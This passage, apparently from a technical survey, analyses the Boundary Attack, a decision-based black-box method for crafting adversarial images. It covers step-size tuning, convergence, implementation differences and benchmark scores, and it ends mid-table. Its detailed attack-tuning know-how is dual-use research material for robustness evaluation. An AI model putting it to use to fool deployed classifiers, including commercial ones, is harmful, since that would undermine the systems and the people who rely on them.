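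At the closest adversarial point, α is zero and so is tan α, and no proposal succeeds whatever the step sizes.

### Where a real boundary differs from the plane

The formula assumes that the current image lies exactly on the boundary, but a successful proposal usually ends slightly inside it. Even a tiny distance inside can make the next proposal much more likely to succeed. With δ = 0.01 and tan α = 1, as before, the orthogonal step succeeds 3% of the time from the boundary, but about 20% of the time if the image lies inside it by just 0.002% of its distance to the original. Actual acceptance rates therefore vary from one step to the next, even if δ, ε and α hardly change.

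Clipping has the opposite effect because it acts like an unplanned source step. On a flat boundary, it makes the orthogonal step less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. The effect is largest for images with many very dark or very bright pixels.

Curvature is harder to assess. In *GeoDA* (2020), Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues base an attack on the same plane model. They justify the model with earlier evidence that the decision boundaries of deep networks have low mean curvature near data samples, though they note that the curvature isn't zero. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that near natural images the boundary is flat in most directions and significantly curved in only a few.

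For a single random move, a few curved directions matter little, because the move spreads its length over all n directions and what counts is the average curvature. We can add this to the calculation. If the boundary bends into the adversarial region with average curvature κ, the term δ/2 becomes

$$\frac{\delta}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\kappa d}{\cos\alpha}\right).$$

The plane is therefore a good model when κd is much smaller than cos α. The approximation tends to improve as the image approaches the original and d shrinks. It is least reliable at the start, when the image is still mostly noise, because the measurements were made near natural images. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* also finds that the curvature is biased towards one sign, so its effects may not average out to zero.

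Decision boundaries may be closer to a plane in networks with defences than in ordinary ones. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) adds to the evidence that adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, makes the boundaries more linear. However, Brunner and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe adversarial regions as often cone-shaped. Near the tip of a cone, the boundary surrounds the image on several sides, so fewer sideways moves would succeed than beside a single plane.

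### What do rejected proposals reveal?

A rejected proposal also contains information about the boundary. If a tiny sideways move in direction t crosses a flat boundary, then T is negative and the opposite move, −t, would have stayed on the adversarial side. The Boundary Attack ignores this information and draws a new direction, which is no more likely to point the right way than the last one was. A rejection affects later proposals only through its effect on the step sizes.

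Several later papers show how the attacker could also use the failures. Rahmati and colleagues multiply each failed direction by −1 and average it with the successful ones to estimate the perpendicular to the boundary. In *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019), each yes-or-no answer becomes a linear constraint that requires the unknown direction to have either a positive or a negative component along that probe. Finding the best direction under these constraints is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2020) similarly treats comparisons between a function's values at two points as one-bit measurements from which the attacker can recover the direction of the gradient.

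Chen and colleagues name the rejected proposals as one source of the Boundary Attack's inefficiency. We can estimate how much information the attack loses with them. If half of the proposals fail, the failures hold half of the information. At the 84% failure rate that Debenedetti and colleagues measured, each failure is less surprising and carries only about 0.25 bits, compared with 2.6 for a success, but the failures together still hold a third of the information.

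The effect on the estimated direction is easy to calculate for tiny moves on a flat boundary. If the attacker adds up N random probe directions, with the failed ones reversed, the cosine of the angle between the sum and v is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2N}{\pi n}}$$

as long as N is much smaller than n. For a photograph, 100 probes give a cosine of 0.021. The 50 or so successes among them would give 0.015 on their own, and the attacker would need about twice as many queries to make up the difference. So by this measure the discarded failures cost a factor of two.

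The one-bit limit is a much bigger obstacle than the waste. Even with every answer used, 1,000 probes give an estimate about 86 degrees away from v, while a random guess would be about 90 degrees away. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) reports the same difficulty in practice. Its estimate of the perpendicular from labels differs greatly from the perpendicular it finds within a restricted plane, and it attributes the difference to having far fewer queries than dimensions, even after reducing the number of dimensions.

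In their closing discussion, Brendel and colleagues suggest improving the search by choosing proposals based on recent successes and failures, which would give the walk a memory beyond its current position and step sizes.

### What would one gradient give?

An attacker who holds the network can compute the gradient of the margin S in one backward pass, which works back through the network from the output to the input and returns the derivative with respect to all n input values. On the boundary, the gradient points along ν, so the attacker gets the whole perpendicular at once. If the boundary is flat, the closest adversarial point follows directly:

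$$x^* = o + \big((x - o)\cdot\nu\big)\,\nu.$$

In the three-coordinate example, (x − o) · ν is 8, so the formula gives (6.4, 4.8, 0). The random walk has to approach this point by trial and error.

On a real network, the boundary is curved, so the attacker has to repeat the calculation. At each step of the gradient-based walk in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, the attacker uses the gradient to approximate the nearby boundary as a plane, then computes the best move within a limited radius. For L2 distance, this walk generally comes close to its final result after about 10 to 20 queries.

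Brendel and colleagues counted the passes each attack used on ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool used about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, while the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes and no backward passes. At one bit per forward pass, the Boundary Attack received at most eight bits for each of the 150,528 input values. A gradient-based attack can lose its advantage in number of passes if the defender has masked the gradient.

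## How does the attack choose its step sizes?

The attacker adjusts the step sizes δ and ε during the attack, according to how often recent proposals succeeded. No single pair works throughout, because source steps that nearly always succeed deep inside the adversarial region almost always fail on the boundary. The largest step with a fair chance of success depends on the boundary angle α, which the attacker doesn't know.

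### The two-stage test

Brendel and colleagues track separate success rates for the sideways move and the source step, because a single rate could not guide both step sizes. They measure these rates by querying the model after each move.

The attacker adjusts δ according to how often the sideways moves succeed, reducing it when the rate is much lower than the 50% expected on a flat boundary and increasing it when the rate is close to 50% or higher. The attacker adjusts ε in the same way using the source steps, reducing it if too few succeed and increasing it if too many do. Brendel and colleagues don't put numbers on "much lower", "too few" or "too many".

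The Boundary Attack's rule for adjusting step sizes is based on trust-region methods, a family of optimisation algorithms. A trust-region algorithm replaces a complicated function with a simple model, often a linear or quadratic one, and takes the best step the model suggests within a certain radius of the current point. It then compares the predicted improvement with the actual one. The radius grows if the two agree and shrinks if they don't. In the Boundary Attack, the simple model is a flat boundary, the prediction is that half of the sideways moves succeed, and the sideways step size δ serves as the radius. A trust-region algorithm can check its model after every step because it has access to the function's value. The Boundary Attack finds out only whether each move succeeded, so it needs dozens of moves to estimate the success rate.

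The attacker can't tell whether a low success rate comes from a curved boundary or from being near the closest adversarial point, but reducing δ helps in both cases.

The attack has converged when ε approaches zero. By then, even tiny steps towards the original image fail.

### Which step sizes are best?

The flat-boundary calculation gives a standard against which to judge these rules. For an image on the boundary, the probability P that a full proposal succeeds depends on the step sizes only through the sum ε/δ + δ/2, and it falls as the sum grows. Each success shortens the distance by the fraction ε, so the attacker wants the largest average gain per proposal, which is εP. For any given ε, the sum is smallest when δ = √(2ε), or equivalently

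$$\epsilon = \frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

The sum is then equal to δ, and the average gain is

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\delta}{\tan\alpha}\right).$$

Larger steps gain more when they succeed but succeed less often. The gain is greatest at

$$\delta \approx 1.19\,\frac{\tan\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \epsilon \approx 0.71\,\frac{\tan^2\alpha}{n}.$$

With these values, about 28% of the sideways moves succeed, and about 12% of the full proposals. About 42% of the source steps that follow a successful sideways move therefore succeed too. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs, the best step sizes are:

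| tan α | Best δ | Best ε |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.092 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.00047 |
| 1 | 0.0031 | 0.0000047 |

When tan α falls tenfold, the best δ also falls tenfold, but the best ε falls a hundredfold. Brendel and colleagues write that the boundary typically looks flatter as the image approaches the original, and that ε has to shrink for the attack to keep making progress. Even on a boundary that is already flat, ε has to shrink because α is getting smaller.

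The calculation also shows that a success rate close to 50% means the sideways moves are shorter than they need to be. If δ is so small that 45% of them succeed, the average gain per proposal is less than half of the maximum, even with the best ε for that δ. At a 40% success rate the gain is 73% of the maximum, and at 20% it is 92%. So an attacker who isn't sure of the right δ should err on the large side. Measuring the gain per query, to account for the second query in the two-stage test, only lowers the best success rate for sideways moves from 28% to about 25%.

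These figures assume that every proposal starts exactly on the boundary, so the best rates in a real attack may be somewhat different.

### The one-fifth rule

A similar problem came up much earlier in research on evolution strategies. The simplest evolution strategy keeps one candidate solution, adds random noise to it, and keeps the changed version if it is better. In the 1970s Ingo Rechenberg, one of the method's inventors, proposed increasing the noise when more than one fifth of the changes succeed and decreasing it when fewer do. One fifth is a compromise between the best success rates for the two simple test problems he analysed, which are about 27% and 18%.

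In the Boundary Attack, the figure to compare with one fifth is the 12% of full proposals that succeed, because every successful full proposal is an improvement. If the attacker kept ε at δ²/2 and adjusted δ until 20% of full proposals succeeded, the average gain would still be about 85% of the maximum. This rule would need only one query per proposal. But it works only if ε and δ are tied together, and the ideal relation between them is derived by assuming a flat boundary. The two-stage test doesn't assume any particular relation.

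### The reference implementation

The original implementation in Foolbox starts both δ and ε at 0.01 and adjusts them by multiplying or dividing by 1.5. It runs for at most 5,000 iterations of up to 25 random directions each. The documentation does not give the success rates that trigger an adjustment or the number of outcomes used to measure them.

Once the image is on the boundary, the formula above gives an ε of 0.00005 for a δ of 0.01, which is 200 times smaller than the starting value of ε. With the default settings, the image starts close to the boundary, because Foolbox blends noise into the original only until the label changes. The adaptation therefore has to reduce ε early on, unless the attacker supplies a starting image deeper inside the adversarial region. Each reduction divides ε by 1.5, so it takes 14 reductions to bring ε below 0.00005.

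The later rewrite, Foolbox 3, keeps the starting values and the factor of 1.5, but it runs for up to 25,000 steps, no longer has a setting for the number of directions per step, and by default updates its success statistics every ten steps. It stops when ε falls below 10⁻⁷. On a flat boundary, the best ε for a photograph reaches this value when tan α is about 0.15, and the image is then only about 1% further from the original than the closest adversarial point. If ε has fallen for another reason, such as a run of bad luck, the attack can stop much earlier. The rewrite leaves out the additional convergence check that the original implementation used to guard against this.

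The rewrite also drops the 64-bit arithmetic that the original used internally. A 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits. When ε is close to 10⁻⁷, a source step changes each pixel by less than a 32-bit number can represent, so rounding errors may be larger than the step.

### Why Brunner and colleagues replaced the scheme

Brunner and colleagues wanted good results from fewer than 15,000 queries. They found that with so few queries, the success statistics were very noisy and adapting the step sizes did more harm than good. They think the original scheme suits an attacker who has plenty of queries and wants to bring the perturbation close to zero.

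The measured success rate is noisy partly because it comes from a small number of outcomes. If the true rate is 42%, the rate measured over 30 source steps will typically fall between 33% and 51%. The outcomes also depend on each other, since each success affects how far the next proposal starts from the boundary.

Correcting bad starting values also takes many queries. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has n = 268,203. If it reaches the boundary where tan α is 10, with δ and ε both still at 0.01, about 40% of the sideways moves succeed but almost none of the source steps do. If the attacker judges ε after every 30 source steps and leaves δ unchanged, each reduction takes about 105 queries, and it takes eleven reductions to reach the best ε for this δ, about 0.00013. By then the attacker has used more than 1,000 queries, most of which brought the image hardly any closer to the original.

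Brunner and colleagues changed both the starting values and the rule. They start with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.002, so the image moves further sideways and a shorter distance towards the original. They report that more proposals succeed and that the attack gets stuck less often.

The flat-boundary formula explains why. The step sizes affect the success rate through the sum ε/δ + δ/2, which is 1.005 for the default pair and 0.065 for theirs. For the 299 by 299 image, the default pair succeeds less than 10% of the time once tan α is below about 400, whereas their pair falls below 10% only when tan α is below about 26. In terms of distance, the default pair already rarely succeeds when the image is 400 times as far from the original as the boundary is, while their pair still works at 30 times. Their pair is also close to the ideal relation, which gives ε = 0.00125 for δ = 0.05.

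Their rule for adjusting the steps is simpler than the original. The attacker counts the failures since the last success and reduces both step sizes towards zero as the count rises. Both return to their starting values after a success or after 50 failures in a row. Such runs of failures happened often with ordinary random noise. Because the rule doesn't use success rates, the attacker doesn't need a second query to find out which of the two moves failed.

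Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack wastes queries from about the 10,000th on, because it keeps returning to steps that are too large. They suggest bringing back part of the original scheme or gradually reducing the starting values.

The formula also suggests that shrinking both step sizes by the same factor has limited benefit, because δ/2 shrinks but ε/δ stays at 0.04. For an image exactly on a flat boundary, even extremely small steps then succeed less than 10% of the time once tan α is below about 16. Smaller steps help mainly when the last success left the image inside the boundary, because a small enough step does not cross it. To keep making good progress near the closest point, the attacker has to shrink ε faster than δ, as the original scheme allows.

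### One name, several attacks

Two researchers who both say that they ran the Boundary Attack may have run quite different procedures.

| | Initial δ | Initial ε | How the steps change | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox, original | 0.01 | 0.01 | by a factor of 1.5, according to success rates | 5,000 iterations of up to 25 directions |
| Foolbox 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | by a factor of 1.5, with different tracking of success rates | 25,000 steps |
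| Brunner and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.002 | shrink after failures, reset after a success or 50 failures | 15,000 queries |
| ARES | 0.5 | 0.01 | never | 20 steps |

The ARES version differs most from the paper. Its code includes a rule that is meant to double the step sizes if more than 50% of the last 100 sideways moves succeeded and halve them if fewer than 20% did, with the same thresholds for the last 30 source steps. However, the code never records any outcomes, so the rule never takes effect. Even if it recorded them, the default limit of 20 steps would end the attack before either record was full.

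With δ fixed at 0.5, the pull of the sphere towards the original image is strong. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs, the flat-boundary calculation gives a success rate below 10% once tan α is under about 78. The limit of 20 proposals matters even more, because even if all of them succeeded, the source steps would reduce the distance by only 18%. Clipping may reduce it further, but an attack that starts from random noise will end with an image that is still mostly noise.

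Foolbox's default settings allow a shorter attack than the original experiments used. With 5,000 iterations of 25 directions each, the attack can make at most 125,000 proposals, or 250,000 queries if every proposal needs two. Brendel and colleagues used an average of 1.2 million forward passes on ResNet-50, nearly five times as many. A researcher who reports a result from these defaults as the Boundary Attack's score is therefore likely to understate what the attack can do with a full query budget.

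## How fast does the walk converge, and to what?

The Boundary Attack shrinks the perturbation quickly at first, then uses most of its queries on small improvements. Brendel and colleagues counted 1.2 million forward passes for it on ResNet-50, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for Carlini-Wagner. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, the Boundary Attack used about 38 times as much computation as Carlini-Wagner and about 27,000 times as much as DeepFool.

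An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. Brendel and colleagues plotted the distance to the original against the number of queries for 12 images until each converged. The plot extends to two million queries, but they note that very few steps are enough for an almost imperceptible perturbation. They also show a targeted attack that starts from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moves towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person sees a cat with no trace of the dog, but the network still classifies the image as a Dalmatian.

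The Dalmatian is a single example, and being "clearly a cat" is a weaker requirement than having a small perturbation. In 2019 Brendel and his co-authors wrote that the attack often needs 100,000 queries, more than in the Dalmatian example, to find a reasonably small perturbation.

Smaller images need fewer queries, but not in proportion to their size. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, ran the Boundary Attack on 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. It used 157,323 queries on the MNIST digits, which have 784 inputs, and 212,093 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072.

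### Why the start is fast and the end is slow

The flat-boundary calculation explains most of this pattern. Let m be the distance from the original image to the boundary, which is also the smallest possible perturbation. An image on the boundary at angle α is then at distance

$$d = \frac{m}{\cos\alpha}.$$

The ratio d/m therefore depends only on the angle.

With the best step sizes for an image on the boundary, δ = 1.19 tan α/√n and ε = 0.71 tan²α/n, about 12% of proposals succeed. Multiplying ε by this probability gives the average relative gain per proposal:

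$$\epsilon P \approx 0.083\,\frac{\tan^2\alpha}{n}.$$

The gain is proportional to the square of tan α. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs, the average proposal shortens the distance by about 0.0055% when tan α is 10, and by a hundredth of that when tan α is 1.

To get the number of proposals, we can treat the walk as a smooth process and let t count the proposals. The logarithm of the distance then falls at the rate just given:

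$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{m}{\cos\alpha} = \tan\alpha\,\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = -0.083\,\frac{\tan^2\alpha}{n}.$$

Dividing both sides by tan²α leaves the rate of change of ln sin α on the left, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\sin\alpha = -\frac{0.083}{n}, \qquad \sin\alpha_t = \sin\alpha_0\; e^{-0.083\,t/n}.$$

If the walk starts very far away, sin α₀ is almost 1. The image has come within k times the smallest possible distance when cos α = 1/k, and this takes

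$$t \approx -\frac{n}{0.166}\,\ln\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{k^2}\right)$$

proposals. For three sizes of image, the formula gives:

| Distance, as a multiple of the minimum | MNIST (n = 784) | CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072) | ImageNet (n = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 190 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 5,300 | 260,000 |
| 1.1 | 8,300 | 32,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1.01 | 19,000 | 73,000 | 3.6 million |

While the image is far away, the formula simplifies to about 6n/k² proposals. The distance is then proportional to 1/√t, so the attacker needs four times as many proposals to halve it. For a photograph, the perturbation is still between nine and ten times the minimum after 10,000 proposals, and about three times the minimum after 100,000. Near the end, the excess over the minimum halves every 4.2n proposals, or about every 630,000 for a photograph. Reaching 1.1 times the minimum takes less than half as many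 proposals as coming within 1% of it.

### How far to trust these numbers

The derivation assumes that the boundary is a plane, that every proposal starts exactly on it, that no pixel is clipped, and that δ and ε always have their best values. The last assumption favors the attack, because the best values depend on α, which the attacker doesn't know. Assuming that each proposal starts on the boundary probably puts the attack at a disadvantage, since real proposals usually start slightly inside the adversarial region.

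The derivation also assumes one query per proposal. The two-stage test of Brendel and colleagues raises the counts by a little under 30%.

The analysis also assumes small steps, and this assumption fails at the very start of the walk. When tan α is 100, the best ε for a photograph is already about 0.05, and for larger angles the approximations break down. This has little effect on the totals. With ε at 0.01, a walk that starts at 1,000 times the minimum distance from the original can get down to 100 times the minimum in about 230 successful steps, and nearly every step succeeds deep inside the adversarial region.

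For ResNet-50, the calculation agrees with experiment in order of magnitude. It predicts that getting close to the minimum takes between several hundred thousand and a few million proposals, and Brendel and colleagues measured 1.2 million queries. A closer comparison would need the true minimum for each of their 20 images, which nobody knows.

The agreement is worse for small images. On CIFAR-10, the walk of Xiao and colleagues took about three times as many queries as the calculation predicts to come within 1% of the minimum, and on MNIST it took about eight times as many. CIFAR-10 images have 3.9 times as many inputs as MNIST images, so the calculation predicts 3.9 times as many queries, but the walk used only 1.35 times as many. Part of the gap may come from the stopping rule, since a walk can keep making proposals long after it has stopped improving. Curvature may also contribute, because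 the perturbations on MNIST are large.

### The same rate in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies also slow down in proportion to the number of inputs. The simplest version, for which Rechenberg proposed the one-fifth rule, is the (1+1) evolution strategy. Its standard test problem is the sphere function, the squared distance to an unknown optimum. *The Quantum Sphere* (2026) gives the known result for a problem with many dimensions. If a is the size of the random change, multiplied by n and divided by the current distance to the optimum, then each step shortens that distance on average by the fraction

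$$\frac{1}{n}\left[a\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{a}{2}\right) - \frac{a^2}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{a}{2}\right)\right],$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The fraction is largest at a = 1.224, where it equals 0.2025/n and about 27% of the changes succeed.

Researchers call this kind of progress linear convergence. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (2021) defines it, loosely, as a constant average decrease in the logarithm of the distance to the optimum. According to *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017), Jens Jägersküpper proved linear convergence on the sphere function with overwhelming probability, at a rate proportional to 1/n.

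The flat-boundary walk closely resembles this process. Its target is the closest adversarial point, which is a distance m tan α from the current image, measured along the boundary. Near the end, tan α is almost equal to sin α, so this distance shrinks by the fraction 0.083/n per proposal. The evolution strategy's rate is also proportional to 1/n, with a constant about 2.4 times larger.

The constant is smaller because the source step is fixed. A source step moves the image along the line to the original and leaves α unchanged, so only sideways moves can reduce the angle. If the attacker could keep exactly the sideways moves that reduce α, then with δ = a tan α/√n, the average decrease in ln sin α per proposal would match the evolution strategy's formula term for term. The best possible rate for random sideways moves on a flat boundary is therefore 0.2025/n. The Boundary Attack also discards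 sideways moves that reduce α too little for the image to stay adversarial after the source step. With ideal step sizes, about 28% of its sideways moves reduce the angle, but only 12% of its full proposals succeed.

Whatever step sizes the attacker chooses, a walk with random sideways moves on a flat boundary therefore needs on average at least about 107,000 proposals to bring a photograph within twice the minimum distance, and at least about 650,000 to come within 1.1 times. The table's figures of 260,000 and 1.6 million apply when the walk loses any room left over after a successful step. A real walk keeps that room, so with well-chosen steps the number of proposals it needs should be between these lower limits and the table's figures.

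*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) says the attack needs many queries because it relies almost entirely on random sampling and neglects past queries. The calculation supports both explanations, but it suggests that better step sizes alone can't fix the reliance on random sampling. The factor 1/n remains as long as the attacker draws sideways directions uniformly from all n dimensions and doesn't use earlier answers to learn which directions are useful.

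### Where the walk comes to rest

On a flat boundary, the walk ends at the closest adversarial point, where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle (α = 0). On a curved boundary, the walk can still come to rest only where the line meets the boundary at a right angle, because whenever α is larger than zero, the attacker can get closer to the original by moving along the boundary in the direction v. When α is zero, small moves along the boundary give no first-order reduction in distance. Chen and colleagues call such a place a stationary point of the attacker's problem, and their own attack provably converges to one when the attacker can compute gradients.

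Pixel limits change the condition slightly. If a pixel is already white in the original image, the attacker can't make it brighter, even if moving perpendicular to the boundary would require it. The line has to be perpendicular to the boundary only in the pixels that are free to move.

A right angle is a local condition, and a curved boundary can meet it in many places. Suppose that an image has only two input values and that the classifier gives the correct label inside an ellipse, which extends from −2 to 2 horizontally and from −1 to 1 vertically. Everything outside is adversarial. Put the original image slightly above the centre, at (0, 0.1). The line from the original is perpendicular to the ellipse in four places:

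| Point on the boundary | Distance from the original | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| top, (0, 1) | 0.9 | the closest adversarial point |
| bottom, (0, −1) | 1.1 | a local minimum |
| near the right end | 2.0 | a local maximum |
| near the left end | 2.0 | a local maximum |

A walk that starts below the ellipse will normally end at the bottom, 22% further from the original than necessary. It would have to go round one of the ends to reach the top in small steps, but the distance there is about 2, and the attacker never accepts a step that increases the distance.

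The ends of the ellipse are not minima, because the ellipse curves around the original more tightly there than a circle through the same point centred on the original. In n dimensions, a stationary point is not a minimum if the boundary curves this tightly around the original in even one direction. A walk should eventually drift away from such a point, but it may take a long time, because tan α is small near any stationary point and a random sideways move has only about 1/√n of its length in the direction that leads out.

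### Does the starting image matter?

Brendel and colleagues call the attack very stable against the choice of starting point. They support this with ten attacks on one image, which produced perturbations that fell into two groups. They interpret these groups as two different minima at similar distances from the original.

Ten walks on one image can't rule out other minima. If a third minimum attracted one start in five, ten walks would miss it about 11% of the time. The starting images were also statistically similar, because an untargeted attack starts from uniform random noise. But the experiment does show that the walks didn't stop at arbitrary places. If they had stalled, we would expect the final distances and perturbations to vary much more.

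Xiao and colleagues found that starting from many places produces better results. Their method runs an existing attack from 30 starting directions and repeatedly replaces the least promising walks with new ones similar to the best so far. Applied to the Boundary Attack, it reduced the average perturbation from 1.13 to 0.99 on MNIST (12%) and from 0.15 to 0.12 on CIFAR-10 (about 20%). Because the figures are rounded, the CIFAR-10 reduction could be anywhere from 14% to 26%. The number of queries rose more than tenfold on both datasets, to about 1.7 million on MNIST and 2.2 million on CIFAR-10.

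Some of this improvement may come from the resampling rather than the variety of starting points. Xiao and colleagues ran a simpler test on MNIST with Sign-OPT, the label-only attack that treats each answer as a linear constraint. They started the attack from several random points and kept the best result for each image. Going from one start to 30 reduced the average perturbation from 1.07 to 0.98, and 100 starts reduced it to 0.91. A single run therefore often ends in a minimum that is not the best, but on these networks the extra perturbation is usually modest.

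The loss can be larger on other kinds of classifier. On one digit, Xiao and colleagues ran Sign-OPT from about 400 random starts against a neural network, and the final distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55. Against gradient-boosted decision trees, they ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. This kind of classifier adds up the answers of many small decision trees, and its boundary has many more local minima. Carlini-Wagner, started from a similar number of points against the neural network, ended between 1.41 and 1.47. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Carlini-Wagner depends less on the starting point because it can move on both sides of the boundary, while label-only attacks improve their solutions only on the boundary.

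The strongest evidence against stability comes from targeted attacks. In *RamBoAttack*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) studied pairs of an original image and a starting image from the target class. They counted a pair as hard for an attack if the perturbation was still at least 0.9 after 50,000 queries. On CIFAR-10 they found hard pairs for the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, and the number depended on the original and target classes.

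They then took 100 of the pairs that were hard for the Boundary Attack, replaced the starting image with ten others chosen at random, and ran the attack from each. The final distance for the same original image varied widely with the starting image. In one case, where the goal was to get a car classified as a dog, the Boundary Attack did better from one of two dog photographs, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump did better from the other. Which starting image is good therefore depends on the attack, and Vo and colleagues know of no way to identify one in advance.

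These results overstate how often the problem occurs, because Vo and colleagues chose images on which the Boundary Attack had already failed. Some of the failures may also be walks that were stopped too early. In the flat-boundary calculation, 50,000 proposals bring a CIFAR-10 image within about 4% of the minimum, but in Xiao and colleagues' experiments the Boundary Attack used more than four times as many queries on images of the same size. On ImageNet the budget is too small, since even the ideal walk would end at about 4.3 times the minimum. Vo and colleagues didn't assemble a set of hard ImageNet pairs for the Boundary Attack because, they say, it doesn't find small perturbations efficiently there.

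To isolate the effect of local minima, Vo and colleagues built a classifier with just two inputs, where the boundary is the curve

$$z_2 = (z_1 - 2)(z_1 - 1)^2(z_1 + 1)^3$$

and points above it belong to the target class. They ran each attack 100,000 times from the same starting point with different random numbers. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never reached the closest adversarial point, and HopSkipJump reached it in 2.5% of its runs. From other starting points, all three could reach it.

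The experiment shows that more random restarts from the same place may not help at all. It is less informative about how often photographs have this problem. In two dimensions the boundary is a curve, so the walk cannot go round a hump. In 150,528 dimensions there are many more ways round, but nobody has measured how often the walk finds one.

The two groups of findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of attack. Brendel and colleagues started an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, from noise, while Vo and colleagues started targeted attacks, which require one particular label, from photographs. The region for a single class is smaller than the region for all wrong labels together and may consist of several separate parts, so the starting point matters more in a targeted attack.

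### What nobody has proved

No convergence theorem is known for the Boundary Attack. Its distance to the original image converges to some value, because the distance never increases and can't fall below zero. But that value need not be the distance at a stationary point. For example, if the attacker began with ε = 0.01 and divided it by 1.5 after every success, the distance would shrink by only about 3% in total, however long the attack ran.

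*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) claimed the first attack with a guaranteed convergence rate in the label-only setting, which implies that the Boundary Attack, published the year before, had no such guarantee. The 2018 attack and the one that Xu and colleagues analyse both search for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is closest. An attacker can measure the distance along any direction by binary search, and that distance usually varies continuously with the direction, so results from ordinary optimisation apply. Those results don't apply to the Boundary Attack, which keeps or discards random proposals and adapts its steps to their success rates.

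Even attacks with theorems cannot guarantee finding the closest adversarial image without strong assumptions. Vo and colleagues rule out such a guarantee because the problem is neither convex nor differentiable, and the lower bound of Nelson and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

The flat-boundary calculation doesn't fill the gap because it describes an ideal walk beside a plane, where there is only one minimum.

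### What a shrinking ε can mean

Brendel and colleagues treat the attack as converged when ε approaches zero. Near a stationary point ε must shrink, because its best value is proportional to tan²α, but it can also become small for other reasons.

One is curvature. If the boundary bends into the adversarial region with average curvature κ, the best ε and the average gain per proposal both shrink by the factor

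$$1 + \frac{\kappa d}{\cos\alpha}.$$

When this factor is 10, the walk is ten times slower than it would be near a flat boundary and ε is ten times smaller, even though the angle may be the same and leave as much room for improvement.

A badly tuned δ has a similar effect. For a photograph at tan α = 1, the adversarial image is 1.41 times as far from the original as it needs to be, and the best δ is about 0.003. If δ has fallen below about 0.00005, the best ε for that δ is below 10⁻⁷, the value at which Foolbox 3 stops. The attacker would then report a converged attack with a perturbation 41% larger than the minimum. The rule for adapting δ should normally prevent this. It is most likely to go wrong when the attacker judges the success rate from few outcomes, or when clipping makes many sideways moves fail.

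The attacker can't distinguish these cases using ε alone. Raising δ and ε again and continuing should bring further progress if the step sizes were at fault. The attacker can also repeat the attack from different starting images. Walks that end at nearly the same distance, as Brendel and colleagues' ten did, have probably reached stationary points, though a better one may lie on a part of the boundary that none of them visited.

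## How small are the perturbations, and do defended or commercial models resist?

On undefended image classifiers, the Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those found by the best gradient-based attacks of 2017. Defences that hide the gradient did little against it, but a small amount of random noise in the classifier defeated it in most later tests. Brendel and colleagues also used it to fool two commercial models, mostly with much larger perturbations.

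### The 2017 experiments

Brendel and colleagues attacked five networks. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the two small networks on which Carlini and Wagner had tested their own attack. For ImageNet, they used pretrained VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 networks. They tested the attack on 1,000 random validation images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 250 images for ImageNet.

An attack's score on a network is the median, over all images, of the squared distance per input value:

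$$\text{score} = \operatorname{median}_j \left( \frac{1}{n} \lVert x^{(j)} - o^{(j)} \rVert_2^2 \right),$$

where j numbers the images. A lower score is better for the attacker. Dividing by n makes networks with different image sizes comparable. The median ignores how badly an attack does on its worst images, so an attack that failed on 40% of them could still score well.

In the untargeted setting, the scores were:

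| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2e-2 | 2.5e-5 | 1.0e-6 | 1.0e-6 | 9.7e-7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3e-3 | 5.8e-6 | 1.9e-7 | 7.5e-8 | 5.2e-8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2e-3 | 7.5e-6 | 5.7e-7 | 2.2e-7 | 7.6e-8 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6e-3 | 5.6e-6 | 2.9e-7 | 1.0e-7 | 6.5e-8 |
| Boundary Attack ÷ best gradient-based score | 1.64 | 0.97 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.25 |

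The score squares the distance, which makes the gaps between attacks look larger. In unsquared distance, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were 28% larger than the best rival's on MNIST, 24% on VGG-19, 15% on ResNet-50 and 12% on Inception-v3, but 2% smaller on CIFAR-10. They were smaller than Carlini-Wagner's on every network except the MNIST one, and smaller than DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

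Brendel and colleagues compared the targeted Boundary Attack only with the Carlini-Wagner attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the target was the next class, so a 3 had to be classified as a 4. On VGG-19 they drew the target at random and used the same target for both attacks.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.8e-3 | 3.0e-5 | 5.7e-6 |
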